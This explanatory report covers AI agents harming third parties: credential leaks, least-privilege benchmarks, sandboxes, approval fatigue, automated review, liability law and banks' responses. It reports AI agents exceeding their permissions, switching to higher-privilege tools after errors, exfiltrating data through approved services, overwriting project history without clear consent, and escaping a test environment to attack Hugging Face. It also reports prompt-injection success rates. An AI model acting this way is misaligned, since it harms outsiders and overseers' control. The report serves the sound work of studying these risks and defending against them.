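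*'I leaked secrets'* (Udinmwen, 2026) relays a similar observation by NordLayer, a security vendor. During a routine code review, a coding assistant couldn't find its configuration file, so it read all the settings stored on the computer and exposed live passwords. The vendor's report counts ten sessions over three weeks in which whole configuration files, with production passwords and tokens for a personnel system, went into the assistant's context. Earlier warnings didn't stop it, possibly because the software hadn't saved them for later sessions. A vendor's report on one assistant shows that this can happen but gives little evidence of how often it does.

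Even a safety feature can expose credentials. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, lets users approve a command and choose not to be asked again. It then saves the command in a settings file, including any password typed into it. The security company Apiiro found 104,185 copies of this file on public GitHub pages, according to iTnews' *"Don't ask again" in Anthropic's Claude Code leaks developer secrets*. About 1% of them, 1,122 files, contained at least one real secret, and two common scanning programs together missed 215 of these. One file contained the owner password for the database behind a medical-records app, so the leak may have put patients at greater risk than the developer. Apiiro didn't test whether the passwords still worked, though one organisation confirmed that its key had been live.

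It is better to keep credentials off the machine where the agent runs. Abdelwahab recommends Railway's connector for agents, which needs no token on disk. The user logs in through a browser and picks the projects the agent may reach, and the service issues short-lived tokens. An agent with a fixed set of tools can still use one on the wrong permitted project, so Abdelwahab's claim that such a set makes it impossible for an agent to go rogue is too strong.

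### Choosing a stronger tool than the task needs

Even if Ana has removed the stray passwords and the assistant has only the tools she meant to give it, it may still pick a more powerful one than it needs. For example, to answer a question about one meeting, it could search her whole workspace, including everyone's emails, instead of just reading the calendar.

Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026), in *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, measured this with a benchmark called ToolPrivBench. Each of its 544 simulated scenarios offers three standard tools and three with higher privileges, and any of the six can finish the task. In one scenario, the agent must change an employee's manager. The standard tools do this through the personnel system, with its usual checks and notifications, while one of the higher-privilege tools writes directly to the database. The first call to each standard tool fails with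 a temporary error, such as a service being down for maintenance.

An agent fails a scenario if it uses a powerful tool before trying every standard one. Six of the 11 models failed more than 30% of the scenarios. Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, failed the most, at 64.9%, while GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GLM-5 each failed less than 10%. Errors made the agents much more likely to use a powerful tool. GPT-5.2 started with one in only five scenarios, but switched to one in 13 scenarios after trying one standard tool and in 35 after trying two. The PocketOS agent also turned to something more powerful after a failure.

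These percentages probably overstate the problem in everyday use, where the first attempt usually works. But the score doesn't count cases where an agent tries each standard tool once and then uses a powerful one, even though a second try would have succeeded.

Telling the model to use the least powerful tool helps a little. In *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026), such an instruction lowered one model's failure rate on this benchmark from 45.2% to 41.2%. It lowered the rate for a version trained to respect privileges from 45.0% to 37.9%. The two versions failed about equally often without the instruction, so the training seemed to help only when the prompt mentioned privileges.

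Labels on the tools work better. Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026), in *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, added a short note to each tool's description, such as "administer, cost 9/10". This cut the failure rate by up to 19.3 percentage points, or half, while a note about response times made no such difference. On most models, however, the notes alone mainly delayed the switch to a powerful tool until the agent had tried every standard one. With the instruction added as well, seven of the eight models finished more scenarios without using any powerful tool. In the best case, the share rose from 18.8% to 51.1%. Biéchy and colleagues found the same pattern with private data sources.

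Even in the best case, almost half the scenarios do not finish safely. The maker of a malicious connector could also label it harmless, so the labels have to come from someone the user trusts. Parkinson and colleagues present them as an easy addition to enforced limits, which seems right. If Ana's mail connector includes a tool that exports the entire mailbox, it is safer for her to disable that tool than to ask the model not to use it.

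### What a sandbox keeps in and what it lets out

In a sandbox, the operating system controls which files an agent's commands can open. If Ana puts only a copy of the bakery's folder in a sandbox, the assistant's commands can't read the florist's papers or her stray passwords, and a mistaken deletion destroys only the copy.

However, connectors often run outside the sandbox, as Bolin noted about Codex, so a mail connector could still open the florist's letters. Anthropic calls sandboxes safe but high-maintenance, because someone has to configure each new capability, and anything that needs the network or the rest of the computer breaks the isolation. A user who needs to get a job done may then loosen the sandbox until it protects very little.

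A sandbox with open internet access mainly protects the owner, by keeping the agent away from the owner's other files. The agent can still affect other people by filling in forms, writing to strangers, attacking a server or publishing a post, as the agent that attacked the matplotlib maintainer did. The data subjects are only partly protected. The agent can't reach the florist's papers because Ana left them out of the sandbox, but it can read the bakery's papers and send them anywhere over the open connection.

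A list of permitted network destinations closes part of this gap. A program outside the model checks each connection and refuses any address that isn't on the list. If Ana permits only the tax office and the bank, a planted instruction can't make the assistant send a client's statement to an attacker's server, and the assistant can't bother the owners of other websites.

But such a list checks where data goes without checking who can read it there. In EchoLeak, the stolen data left through an approved Microsoft service. Data can also leak through an approved site by accident. Tom's Hardware's *AI agents inadvertently leak 13,000+ internal screenshots from 300 organizations* describes findings by the security company Glow about coding agents that used screenshots to show reviewers their changes. The agents' command-line tools couldn't attach images to private code on GitHub, so the agents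 stored the images in public folders on the same site and linked to them. The screenshots included client information and financial data. A company whose developers use GitHub has to allow it, so a list of approved sites would have let all these uploads through.

Mail is even harder to limit this way. If the list includes Ana's mail service, the assistant can write to anyone. She would need a separate list of permitted recipients, but the supplier would have to be on it, so the friendly reply that disclosed the bakery's loss would pass both checks.

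### What Lockdown Mode switches off

Some companies sell a ready-made set of restrictions. OpenAI's Lockdown Mode, introduced in 2026, limits the ways ChatGPT can send data out. *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* calls it a deterministic setting, meaning that software applies fixed rules instead of leaving the decision to the model. The table is based on the help page *Lockdown Mode*.

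| Feature | In Lockdown Mode |
|---|---|
| Web browsing | Stored copies of pages only, so results may be old or missing |
| Deep research and agent mode | Off |
| Images from the web | ChatGPT may not fetch or display them |
| Downloading files for analysis | Off, though users can still upload their own |
| Network access for code written in Canvas, an editing window | Off |
| Connected apps on personal accounts | No live access or changes where these conflict with the protections |
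| Connected apps in managed workspaces | The administrator decides |
| Memory and sharing of conversations | Unchanged |
| Network access in Codex | Unchanged |

Of the lethal trifecta, this setting removes most of the outgoing channels but leaves the private data and the untrusted content. OpenAI acknowledges that an instruction planted in an uploaded PDF can still reach the model and cause a wrong answer. The company says the setting substantially reduces the risk of data theft but can't guarantee to prevent it.

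Ana would lose most of what she wanted from an assistant. She could upload the supplier's email and the bakery's accounts and get a draft reply, but she would probably have to find the papers and send the mail herself. She couldn't rely on it for this week's tax rules either, because it might be reading an old copy of the page. The mode may still suit her for a few especially sensitive clients. She can turn it off for a single chat, which is convenient but makes it easy to give up the protection when she is in a hurry.

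OpenAI advises workplace administrators not to permit a write action, which changes something in a connected app, unless they can confirm that a malicious actor wouldn't see the result. A note in a private calendar might pass this test, but a comment on a public page or a reply to an unvetted supplier would fail. The rule only guards against data theft, and a false note in a colleague's calendar can still mislead the colleague even though it stays inside the company.

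### Drafts, delays and records

Ana could let the assistant draft emails but send them herself. This is one of the few measures that can protect both the recipient and the people mentioned in the email, because a person sees the text before it is sent. It works only if the assistant's credential can't send mail. Telling the assistant in its prompt to write only drafts isn't enough, since the PocketOS agent also had restrictions in its prompt and they didn't stop it.

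A delay gives the owner time to undo an action. It suits deletions well, because usually nobody outside has relied on them yet. The delay has to cover every route to the same action, as Railway learned from the difference between its website and its API. Someone also has to check the action before the delay ends. If Ana's mail program holds each message for ten minutes and the assistant writes at six in the morning, every message will have gone by the time she wakes, and she can't take back an email the supplier has already read.

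Logs don't prevent harm, but they help the owner find out what happened. Without a record of tool calls, Ana couldn't tell which clients' papers the assistant had sent to the wrong address, so she couldn't warn those clients. Logs help outsiders only if the owner reads them and tells those outsiders what happened. OpenAI discovered the Medicare break-in from its own records, but the Australian agency didn't know about it until OpenAI wrote to them.

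### How carefully do people read approval requests?

When software can't tell whether an action is safe, the usual solution is to ask a person to approve it. The best figures on how people respond to these requests come from Anthropic and cover programmers. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of the permission requests they see. An earlier Anthropic article gave 93%.

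A high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless. If 97 of 100 requests are harmless, a perfect reviewer approves 97. Anthropic's experiment is more informative because it measured how often people refuse a dangerous request. An outside firm hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them what the study was measuring. In each session, the firm replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it.

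Fatigue partly explains why testers approved so many dangerous commands. They refused about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Shorter sessions alone wouldn't solve the problem, because even fresh testers approved most of them. Some may not have understood the command, and others may not have cared because they were working in a test environment and had nothing to lose. A programmer looking after a real customer database would presumably do better. Anthropic published these figures to explain why it was replacing approval requests with an automated product, so an independent study would be useful.

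People who get too many approval requests find ways to avoid them. By Anthropic's count, 62% of users had at some time switched the checks off or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off. Approval of individual actions can therefore turn into a standing permission that nobody reviews.

### What would make a request worth reading?

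Users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for a whole job, compared with 3% of requests to approve a single action. Much of this is probably disagreement about how to do the work rather than about safety, but it still suggests that people read plans. Plans come less often and describe the purpose of the work in terms a person can judge, while a single command may be hard to understand without the steps around it.

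A good approval request would give Ana the information she needs to say no. "Allow send_mail?" gives her almost none. A better request would show the supplier's address, the full text and the attachments, and point out that one sentence contains a figure from the bakery's accounts that the supplier hasn't seen before. It would also show whether she can undo the action. Railway's website does something similar for technical changes. It collects them, shows the differences and applies nothing until the user confirms.

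Ordinary software should build the approval request from the actual tool call. A model that has followed a planted instruction may describe a theft as a routine reply if it writes the request itself. Anthropic's automated reviewer doesn't see the agent's explanations, so they can't lead it to a bad decision.

Ana also needs to get few enough approval requests that she can read each one. She could let the assistant read the bakery's folder and write drafts freely, and have it ask only before it sends something, pays someone or deletes a file. This would save her little time on a day with many replies to suppliers, though, because she should check each reply.

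### Letting a second model decide

Anthropic's alternative, auto mode, sends risky actions to a second model that blocks those it considers dangerous or beyond what the user asked for. In October 2026 the company announced that auto mode would become the default for new sessions in most of its apps on several plans, so people who never write code would also rely on it.

In the experiment with the testers, auto mode blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 89.0%. People caught only six of the 116 it let through. Adding a human check would therefore have raised the share blocked to 89.6%, at least with reviewers as inattentive as these.

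The clearly dangerous commands in that experiment may have been easier to spot than real mistakes. An earlier version of auto mode missed 17% of 52 overeager actions agents had attempted during real work at Anthropic. With so few cases, the true rate could be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the second model had identified the danger but accepted weak evidence that the user had agreed. For example, one user had said "clean up the PR", and the model treated this as permission to overwrite the project's history. Anthropic writes that auto mode doesn't replace careful human review where the stakes are high.

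Automated review also makes prompt injection less likely to succeed. In an evaluation that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, 19.03% of attacks succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol when OpenAI's Codex ran with full access, and 5.83% when Codex used its own automatic reviewer. Three Claude models were each attacked 720 times in auto mode, and no attack succeeded. But attacks on the latest Claude models succeeded only 0.09% of the time without auto mode, so the test shows little about what auto mode added.

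Both kinds of approval check whether the user wants the action. Anthropic's default rules give other people some protection, such as a block on changing shared resources that the agent didn't create. In one case from Anthropic's log, a user asked an agent to cancel "my job", and the agent chose the job with the most similar name, which could have been a colleague's. But if Ana clearly asks for payment reminders to be sent to 40 customers, neither she nor the second model has a reason to refuse, and nobody asks the customers. Auto mode also doesn't review file reads, so it won't stop the assistant from reading files it doesn't need.

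### Who gets the protection?

The table applies each measure separately to Ana's assistant. Recipients are the people who get the assistant's mail, and other outsiders include the owners of websites it visits.

| Measure | Owner | Data subjects | Recipients | Other outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow, short-lived credentials | Yes, if no broader credential is within reach | Yes, for papers the credential can't open | Only if it can't send mail | Only for services it can't reach |
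| Read-only access | Against deletions and payments | Against lost records, but not disclosure | Only if no other tool can send | Little |
| File sandbox, open internet | Yes, for files outside it | Only if their papers are outside it | No | No |
| List of network destinations | Partly | Partly, since strangers may read a permitted site | Only if mail is off the list | Yes, for sites off the list |
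| Drafts instead of sending | Yes, if Ana reads them | Yes, if she notices their details | Yes, if she notices errors | Little |
| Delay and undo | Yes, mainly for deletions | Against lost records, but not disclosure | Only until the mail leaves | Little |
| Logs | Afterwards | Only if Ana tells them | Only if Ana tells them | Only if Ana tells them |
| Approval of each action | Weakly, if requests are frequent | Only if Ana considers them | Only if Ana considers them | Only if Ana considers them |
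| Automated review | Fairly well | Against obvious leaks | Little, if Ana asked for the mail | Partly, under rules on shared resources |
| Lockdown Mode | Yes, against most data theft | Yes, against most data theft | Mostly, where it blocks sending | Mostly, since live web access is off |

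## Who answers for harm to outsiders, and what can outsiders do?

Suppose Ana's safeguards fail and her assistant tells the flour supplier about the bakery's loss. The bakery now has to pay for flour on delivery, and its owner wants compensation, which she could seek from Ana, the company that built the assistant, or the company that trained the model inside it. *When a rogue AI agent hacks a company, who is liable?* (Stan, August 2026) found no settled answer for agents that break into other companies when nobody told them to. Existing law handles harms like the bakery's better, though it varies by country and leaves large gaps.

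### Who could be responsible, and on what grounds?

Ana is the first candidate to answer for the harm, as both owner and user. In a larger firm, the employer would usually answer for what an employee did with the agent at work. Other candidates are the agent's developer, which chose the tools and default settings, and the model provider, which trained the model. These are often the same company.

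| Legal ground | Most likely target | What it covers | Main obstacle for an outsider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agency | The owner, or a client the owner acts for | Promises and statements in the owner's name | Helps people who relied on a message, but rarely people it mentions |
| Negligence | Any of the four | Harm from a lack of reasonable care | Courts often reject claims for purely financial loss |
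| Product liability | Agent developer, model provider | Injury and damage from a defective product | Rarely covers disclosed secrets |
| Computer-misuse law | Whoever meant to get in | Access without permission | Usually requires intent |
| Data protection | Whoever decides how to use the data | Improper handling of personal data | The person has to find out about it |

Courts can treat a software assistant's messages as its owner's, even though software can't strictly be an agent in law, where the word means a person who acts for someone else. In 2024, a tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to pay a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about a refund. The airline had denied responsibility for the chatbot, but the tribunal held it responsible because the chatbot was part of its website. By similar reasoning, if Ana's assistant promises payment by Friday, the supplier can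 argue that Ana made the promise, and perhaps that the bakery did, because she acts for it.

A negligence claim doesn't require a contract. Ana was arguably careless if she opened all 12 clients' folders to an assistant that needed one invoice. The developer was arguably careless if its default settings let the assistant send mail without approval. The model provider is furthest from the harm and can argue that it chose neither the files nor the tools. But the bakery has lost only money, and courts in many common-law countries rarely award damages for negligence that causes only financial loss.

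People who never used a product have started to sue its provider. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker’s Delusion Through ChatGPT* describes a suit alleging that OpenAI knew a woman's stalker was dangerous. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) reports that Florida has sued OpenAI over ChatGPT, claiming negligence and strict liability, which doesn't require proof of carelessness. Both cases concern a chatbot, but if the courts accept these claims, outsiders will find it easier to sue over an agent.

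The EU's new Product Liability Directive applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It counts software as a product, and the injured person doesn't need to have bought it. But it covers only injury, damaged property, and lost data that the person didn't use for work. It wouldn't cover the bakery's lost credit or the disclosure of an employee's salary.

Computer-misuse laws, such as the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, generally apply to people who intentionally break into a system. An owner who asks an agent to research medicine spending, as in the Medicare case, doesn't intend a break-in. This may be why Zweifel-Keegan, in *A view from DC*, thinks US consumer-protection law covers the acts of autonomous agents but criminal hacking law may not.

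### No contract and no name

The bakery is better off than most outsiders because it hired Ana and can rely on its contract with her. Marek, the employee whose pay the insurer could work out from two wage totals, and the supplier each have a contract with the bakery, but none with Ana, the developer or the model provider. Ana's agreement with the developer probably limits what the developer owes her, and it gives Marek no rights.

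An outsider may not know whom to complain to. The supplier can reply to Ana's address, but the operator of a website that her assistant visits may see only a network address belonging to the company that runs the assistant. The owner of the agent that attacked the matplotlib maintainer came forward only anonymously, so the maintainer had nobody to sue.

Even if the outsider finds the owner, the owner usually has the evidence. Brinsa (2026), in *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi*, expects responsibility to fall on the people who designed the instructions, granted the authority and controlled the evidence. That is a sensible way to assign blame, but Marek can't show that Ana gave her assistant too much access unless he sees its settings and logs. A court may order her to produce them, but few people would sue over one email.

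### What European data-protection law requires

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is unusually helpful to outsiders because it protects people even if they have no contract with whoever holds their data. Most of its duties fall on the controller, who decides why and how to process personal data. A processor handles data on a controller's behalf. A bookkeeper may be either, depending on how much she decides about the processing.

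If Ana is a processor for the bakery, she needs its written authorisation before she brings in another processor, such as the company that runs her assistant. This gives the bakery a say in whether she uses that company, which no software setting does. Marek has no such say, only a right to information about who receives his data. A notice that mentions "IT service providers" may be enough to satisfy that right, so he might never learn that an agent reads his payslip.

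The controller needs a lawful reason to use the data and must use no more of it than necessary (data minimisation), which is hard to reconcile with an assistant that searches every folder to answer a question about one invoice. Marek can ask for a copy of his data and, in some cases, for its deletion, though deletion will be difficult if the assistant has copied his details into its memory. If a leak is likely to put him at high risk, the controller must tell him. He can claim compensation for distress as well as lost money, but must show that he suffered actual harm.

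The GDPR doesn't apply to individuals who use data for purely personal purposes, so the Meta employee whose assistant read her sister's Signal message probably owed her sister nothing under it. But the exemption doesn't cover companies that provide the means for such use, so Meta may still have had duties to the sister. Regulators can also act for people who never signed up, as Ireland's did when it asked X to stop training models on third parties' data. This is probably more useful to most outsiders than the right to sue, because a regulator can demand records that outsiders can't see.

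### California's case against OpenAI

In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents got out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* names no other state as a plaintiff. A coalition that includes Pennsylvania has demanded transparency about the breach, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. At least eight states had already sued OpenAI, but over harm from its chatbot, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

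California alleges that OpenAI violated the state's Unfair Competition Law by misleading the public about the safety of its tests and letting agents enter other organisations' systems without permission. It also calls the testing a public nuisance, which in California means a harm that affects a community or a considerable number of people. A nuisance claim suits outsiders well because it doesn't depend on a contract between the company and the people at risk.

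The California Attorney General argues that the attack was "entirely foreseeable". OpenAI allegedly knew that its models could behave destructively, removed safeguards for testing, and missed signs that agents had already escaped. Clubic's *OpenAI aurait perdu le contrôle de ses agents IA* lists some of these signs from the complaint. Someone spotted an agent on the internet on 26 May, a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, and a service failed on 4 July. Tests resumed three days later without closer monitoring. If California can prove this sequence, OpenAI will struggle to argue that nobody could have expected an escape.

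Bonta also refers to "80 known incidents". IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* points out that these are losses of control that OpenAI itself reported, not 80 confirmed attacks. According to Smalley (2026), in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*, the state says OpenAI refused to give investigators details of all of them.

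CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports OpenAI's spokesman as saying that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem every major AI lab has identified. He said the company had worked constructively with the attorney general and made an extensive effort to address such behaviour. If other labs have the same problem, that may affect what a court considers reasonable care, but it doesn't rebut the claim that OpenAI's own assurances were misleading. No court has ruled on either claim.

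California wants the court to order changes and to make OpenAI give up profits from the alleged misconduct. It also asks for $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If the court counted 80 losses of control as one violation each, the two named defendants would owe

80 × 2 × $2,500 = $400,000.

A court could count very differently, for instance by how many people a false statement reached. Even so, an order to change how OpenAI tests its models may matter more than the penalties.

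Hugging Face may get little if the state wins. Its security team worked full-time for two weeks dealing with the attack, according to Clubic. Civil penalties go to public funds, and the state's request for restoration covers money or property that OpenAI acquired, which probably excludes the value of that work. PYMNTS's *OpenAI’s Agents Broke Out, and California Sent the Bill* (2026) observes that the company that was hacked pays for the cleanup. Hugging Face would probably have to bring its own claim to recover the cost.

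### Is "the agent did it" a defence?

OpenAI has described the attack as evidence that agents can "take dangerous actions that no human directed", according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI* (2026). Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), objects to such descriptions. On 25 September he promised to resist "this anthropomorphising of these tools" and suggested that developers who instruct agents would be liable for the harm, as The Straits Times' *US trade commission chair suggests AI developers should be liable* reports.

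Ferguson also said that reviews of audit trails had shown these systems following their instructions. That is only partly true of the July attack. According to KQED, OpenAI had told the models to hack, but not to leave the test environment or break into another company. Ferguson doesn't need that claim, though. Many legal systems hold a dog's owner responsible for a bite that nobody ordered, and a company that tells software to hack can likewise be held responsible for where it tests that software.

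His position is harder to apply to Ana. OpenAI developed, owned and used its test agents, so it didn't matter which role carried the responsibility. Ana gave the instruction, but another company built the tool. *The FTC Chairman Issues a Warning to AI Companies About 'Rogue' AI* (Bolt, 2026) summarises Ferguson's view as holding the human operators accountable, which would point to Ana. Zweifel-Keegan recalls that in 2024 Ferguson opposed an FTC order against Rytr, whose writing tool could generate fake reviews, partly because the deception would come from the tool's users. If regulators reason this way about agents, an outsider may have a claim only against a self-employed bookkeeper who can't afford to pay.

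Ferguson's remarks are not binding. The most practical one may be his suggestion that the FTC could act against AI developers with the same powers it has over companies that hide data breaches. A duty to give early notice would have helped the Australian agency in the Medicare case.

### How the banks responded

Most outsiders can't wait for the law to settle, and some have started to protect themselves. In October 2026, major US banks detected AI agents in customers' accounts, and some of the agents were trying to make transactions, according to an Axios report relayed by Tom's Hardware's *US banks scramble to restrict AI agent activity*. Some agents phoned the bank. IBTimes UK's *Unauthorized AI Agents Are Already Inside Bank Accounts* (2026) notes that some customers had given agents their login details.

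An agent that uses a customer's password looks like the customer to the bank. National Law Review's *Major Banks Move to Block or Limit Customer-Directed AI Agents* explains that the agent gets all the customer's permissions, has no limits of its own and leaves no separate record. The table combines information from this article and The Paypers' *Citi and BofA restrict AI agent access to accounts*.

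| Bank | Response to outside agents | What customers can still do |
|---|---|---|
| JPMorgan Chase | No agents acting inside accounts. From January 2027, giving an agent access authorises everything it does | Share read-only data through approved services |
| Charles Schwab | Blocks unauthorised agents | Schwab is developing connections that can't move money |
| Citigroup | No agent logins or direct transactions | Share limited read-only data |
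| Bank of America | Limits access to deposits until it is clear who is liable for payments | The bank wants a person to approve money leaving an account |
| Wells Fargo | No outright block. From 24 November, counts an agent's transactions as authorised by the customer | Use agents at their own risk |

In November, Citigroup, Citizens and PNC also made customers responsible for what their agents do, even when someone hacks the agent, according to TechRadar's *Major US banks crack down on AI agent use by customers*.

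The banks were responding mostly to the risk of harm. IBTimes UK's *US Banks Block AI Agents From Customer Accounts* found no proof of widespread unauthorised transfers or customer losses. Schwab said it was blocking agents 10 to 20 times a week, which is not many for a large brokerage.

Read-only access addresses much of that risk. The bank gives an approved service a separate credential, so the bank can identify the service and refuse any payment, even if the model requests one. This protects the customer's money but not the privacy of people named in the bank statements, such as Marek.

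Banks also have a financial reason to keep agents out. US checking accounts pay an average of 0.1% interest, and an agent could move idle money to accounts that pay 3.3% to 5%. The Paypers cites an estimate that it would cost JPMorgan, Bank of America and Wells Fargo $47 billion a year to pay 3% on deposits that now earn no interest. This is a good reason to check the banks' claims about security, but their point about shared passwords holds whatever their motives. A rule that let customers approve each transfer would protect their money while still allowing agents to move it to accounts that pay more.

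The new liability terms are harder to defend. They protect the bank, but they don't make a mistaken payment less likely, and they may leave an outsider with the loss. Suppose the bakery had an account under such terms and gave Ana access, and her assistant then paid a forger. The bank might treat the payment as the bakery's own, although the bakery never chose to use an agent. US law limits consumers' losses from unauthorised transfers, and a contract can't remove that protection. But a business account may not qualify, and the protection generally doesn't cover a transfer by someone to whom the consumer gave the password. How courts will apply that exception to software is unclear. Officials have privately welcomed the banks' restrictions but think the law on authorisation and liability may need to be clarified.

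### Labels and contribution rules

Banks could set different limits for agents and people if agents identified themselves. Meta says it is developing a protocol called Poppy for notifying companies when a personal agent is acting for a customer. The EU's AI Act requires providers to make sure people know when they are dealing directly with an AI system, unless this is obvious. With such a notice, the flour supplier would know that software wrote the reply, but would still need to know who owns the agent and whether that person approved the message.

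The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) launched an AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026 that includes work on agents' identity and security. With a common standard, each website would not have to invent its own test. But NIST's standards are voluntary, and criminals have no reason to label their agents. Labels are therefore most useful after honest mistakes, when the outsider mainly needs someone to contact.

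Some open-source projects instead require a person to take responsibility. Matplotlib asks for a human who understands the proposed change. The Linux kernel's rules forbid agents to add the sign-off that certifies a contributor's right to submit the code, so a person has to add it. This is easier to apply than a ban on AI-generated code, because maintainers don't have to prove how someone wrote a change. But they still have to judge whether the person understands it, and contributors can lie.

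### Who pays for these defences?

Each defence gives work to people who gain nothing from the agent. Maintainers write and enforce rules, and Signal's engineers had to build settings to guard against other companies' assistants. National Law Review suggests that banks prepare scripts for staff who help customers withdraw an agent's access. This extra work can affect people who have never used an agent, through higher bank fees or slower replies from a volunteer project.

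The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued in 1970 that the cost of an accident should generally fall on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply. For many of the harms here, that is the owner or the developer. Ana can restrict her assistant to one folder in a few minutes, and its developer can make that the default for every customer, whereas the flour supplier would have to check every email from every bookkeeper. Sometimes the outsider is better placed to prevent the harm, as when a bank can refuse a payment that a fooled model requests. Even then, the bank could charge the agent's developer for access. The US open-banking rule might have prevented such fees, but a court has blocked its enforcement, and regulators are reconsidering whether to allow the fees. A bank can bargain over the fee because developers want access to its customers, but a volunteer maintainer can usually only close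 the request.

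## How can someone decide what to connect and test the result?

Ana has to make most of the decisions that protect other people before she connects anything. She can take them in this order:

1. State the job.
2. List what the agent can read, who can write to it and where it can send.
3. Name the people each route can affect.
4. Remove the routes the job doesn't need.
5. Choose a design for the routes that remain.
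6. Decide which actions a person must release.
7. Test the result.
8. Set the conditions for disconnecting it.

The order saves work, because a route that Ana removes in step 4 needs no design, no approval and no test.

### From a job to a short list of routes

"Handle my email" is a poor description of a job because it gives Ana no reason to leave anything out. "Tell the bakery's suppliers when it will pay them" is much better because it names one client, one group of recipients and the one fact they need.

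In step 2, Ana should check what each tool returns rather than rely on its name. In *AgentPrivArena*, Wang and Zhang (2026) gave test agents 28 tools for mail, chat, calendars and similar services, and sorted them into tools that find records, read them or write something. Some of the tools for finding records also returned the text of messages, so an assistant allowed only to search a mailbox may also be reading it. The outgoing routes include search queries, notes to memory and messages to other agents, which Lahjouji and Colaco count among the places where data leaks.

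| Route | People it can affect | Does the job need it? |
|---|---|---|
| Bakery's folder | The bakery's owner, employees and customers | Yes |
| Other clients' folders | 11 other clients and everyone in their papers | No |
| Emails from the bakery's suppliers | The suppliers, and anyone a planted instruction could harm | Yes |
| Rest of the mailbox | Everyone who writes to Ana | No |
| Web search | People named in a query, and owners of websites | No |
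| Memory | People named in saved notes | No |
| Outgoing mail | The recipient and anyone the mail mentions | Yes |

Ana can remove four of the seven routes, which reduces the number of clients at risk from 12 to one. The assistant still isn't safe, because the other three routes make up the whole lethal trifecta. In step 5 she could look for a product with label checks or a fixed plan. She could also replace the bakery's folder with a short list of approved payment dates, so that the assistant has no information about the bakery's loss to disclose.

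*Safe Personal RSI* (2026) describes a test case in which a buyer offers 70% of the asking price for something the user is selling. The buyer can propose terms, but only the user can accept them. For step 6, this suggests that the model should need a person's approval to send a payment date that isn't on the list, a change of bank details, or one client's figures to anyone but that client. Sometimes that person should be someone other than Ana. If a lender wants the bakery's accounts, for example, the bakery's owner should decide.

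### Three set-ups for Ana's assistant

Ana could stop at summaries, let the assistant draft replies, or let it do everything.

| Set-up | Leaks that remain | Who bears them | Work Ana loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads everything, only summarises | The company that runs the model receives every paper the assistant opens. Planted text can distort a summary, and an image or link in it can carry data out | All 12 clients, the people in their papers, and anyone Ana treats wrongly because of a false summary | She writes and sends every reply |
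| Drafts replies from the bakery's folder | The model's company receives the bakery's papers. Ana may miss a private figure or a false promise in a draft | The bakery, its employees and the supplier | She picks the folder and checks every draft, and no replies go out overnight |
| Reads everything and sends freely | Private details, false promises and strangers' instructions can all go out in her name | All 12 clients, the people in their papers, and everyone who gets the mail | Almost none, until she has to repair a mistake |

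The summarising assistant is the safest of the three for the supplier, because only Ana writes to the supplier. But it is worse for the florist than the drafting assistant, which never opens the florist's papers. Ana should also check what permission the drafting assistant needs, because some mail services combine permission to write drafts with permission to send them.

If Ana sends 1,000 messages a month and takes a minute to check each draft, she spends almost 17 hours a month checking. Software can instead hold only the messages that look risky for her to check. Olieslagers, Pujol and colleagues (2026), in *Trust and Task Completion in the World of Consumer AI Agents*, tested this with Fo, their company's own assistant. Fo avoided violations such as unapproved emails in 94% of the runs that contained a trap, compared with 59% to 75% for three models with only basic instructions. With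 these checks on, the model still tried to send much the same unrequested emails, but the software held them and asked the user.

The simulated user had to answer Fo 0.82 times per run, compared with 0.23 to 0.50 times for the basic set-ups. In most of the messages it changed, Fo's privacy check removed a detail the user had asked to share. These results come from a vendor testing its own product, though the vendor also published these drawbacks.

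### How to test for harm to outsiders

Nobody should run these tests on real clients. The tester needs a second mailbox, and invented clients and suppliers whose inboxes the tester controls. Wang and Zhang ran their six services on a closed network, so no message could reach a real person.

Marked dummy records show where information goes. The tester puts a unique value, such as a balance of €4,817.36, in each invented client's papers, then searches for it in everything the assistant sent or saved. In *SovereignPA-Bench* (2026), agents do errands such as booking a flight while holding 12 invented personal details, and the simulated booking site records each detail that arrives, even in a free-text note. But a search for exact values would miss a disclosure such as "the bakery has had a difficult year", so someone also has to read a sample of the messages.

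The test should include messages from invented strangers, with both ordinary questions and planted instructions. Olieslagers and colleagues pair each trap with a control in which the assistant should act, so it can't pass by refusing everything. Ana's trap could be a supplier who asks why the bakery is paying late. In the control, the bakery's owner could ask for last year's result, which the assistant should give her.

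Tests should spread requests from a non-owner over several messages, since Ash gave away its owner's mail after a series of small requests. The tester then has to establish exactly what the agent disclosed. When Shapira and colleagues tested Jarvis this way, the researcher asked the agent to check whether it had left out any emails. Comparing the stored mail with the replies would be more reliable.

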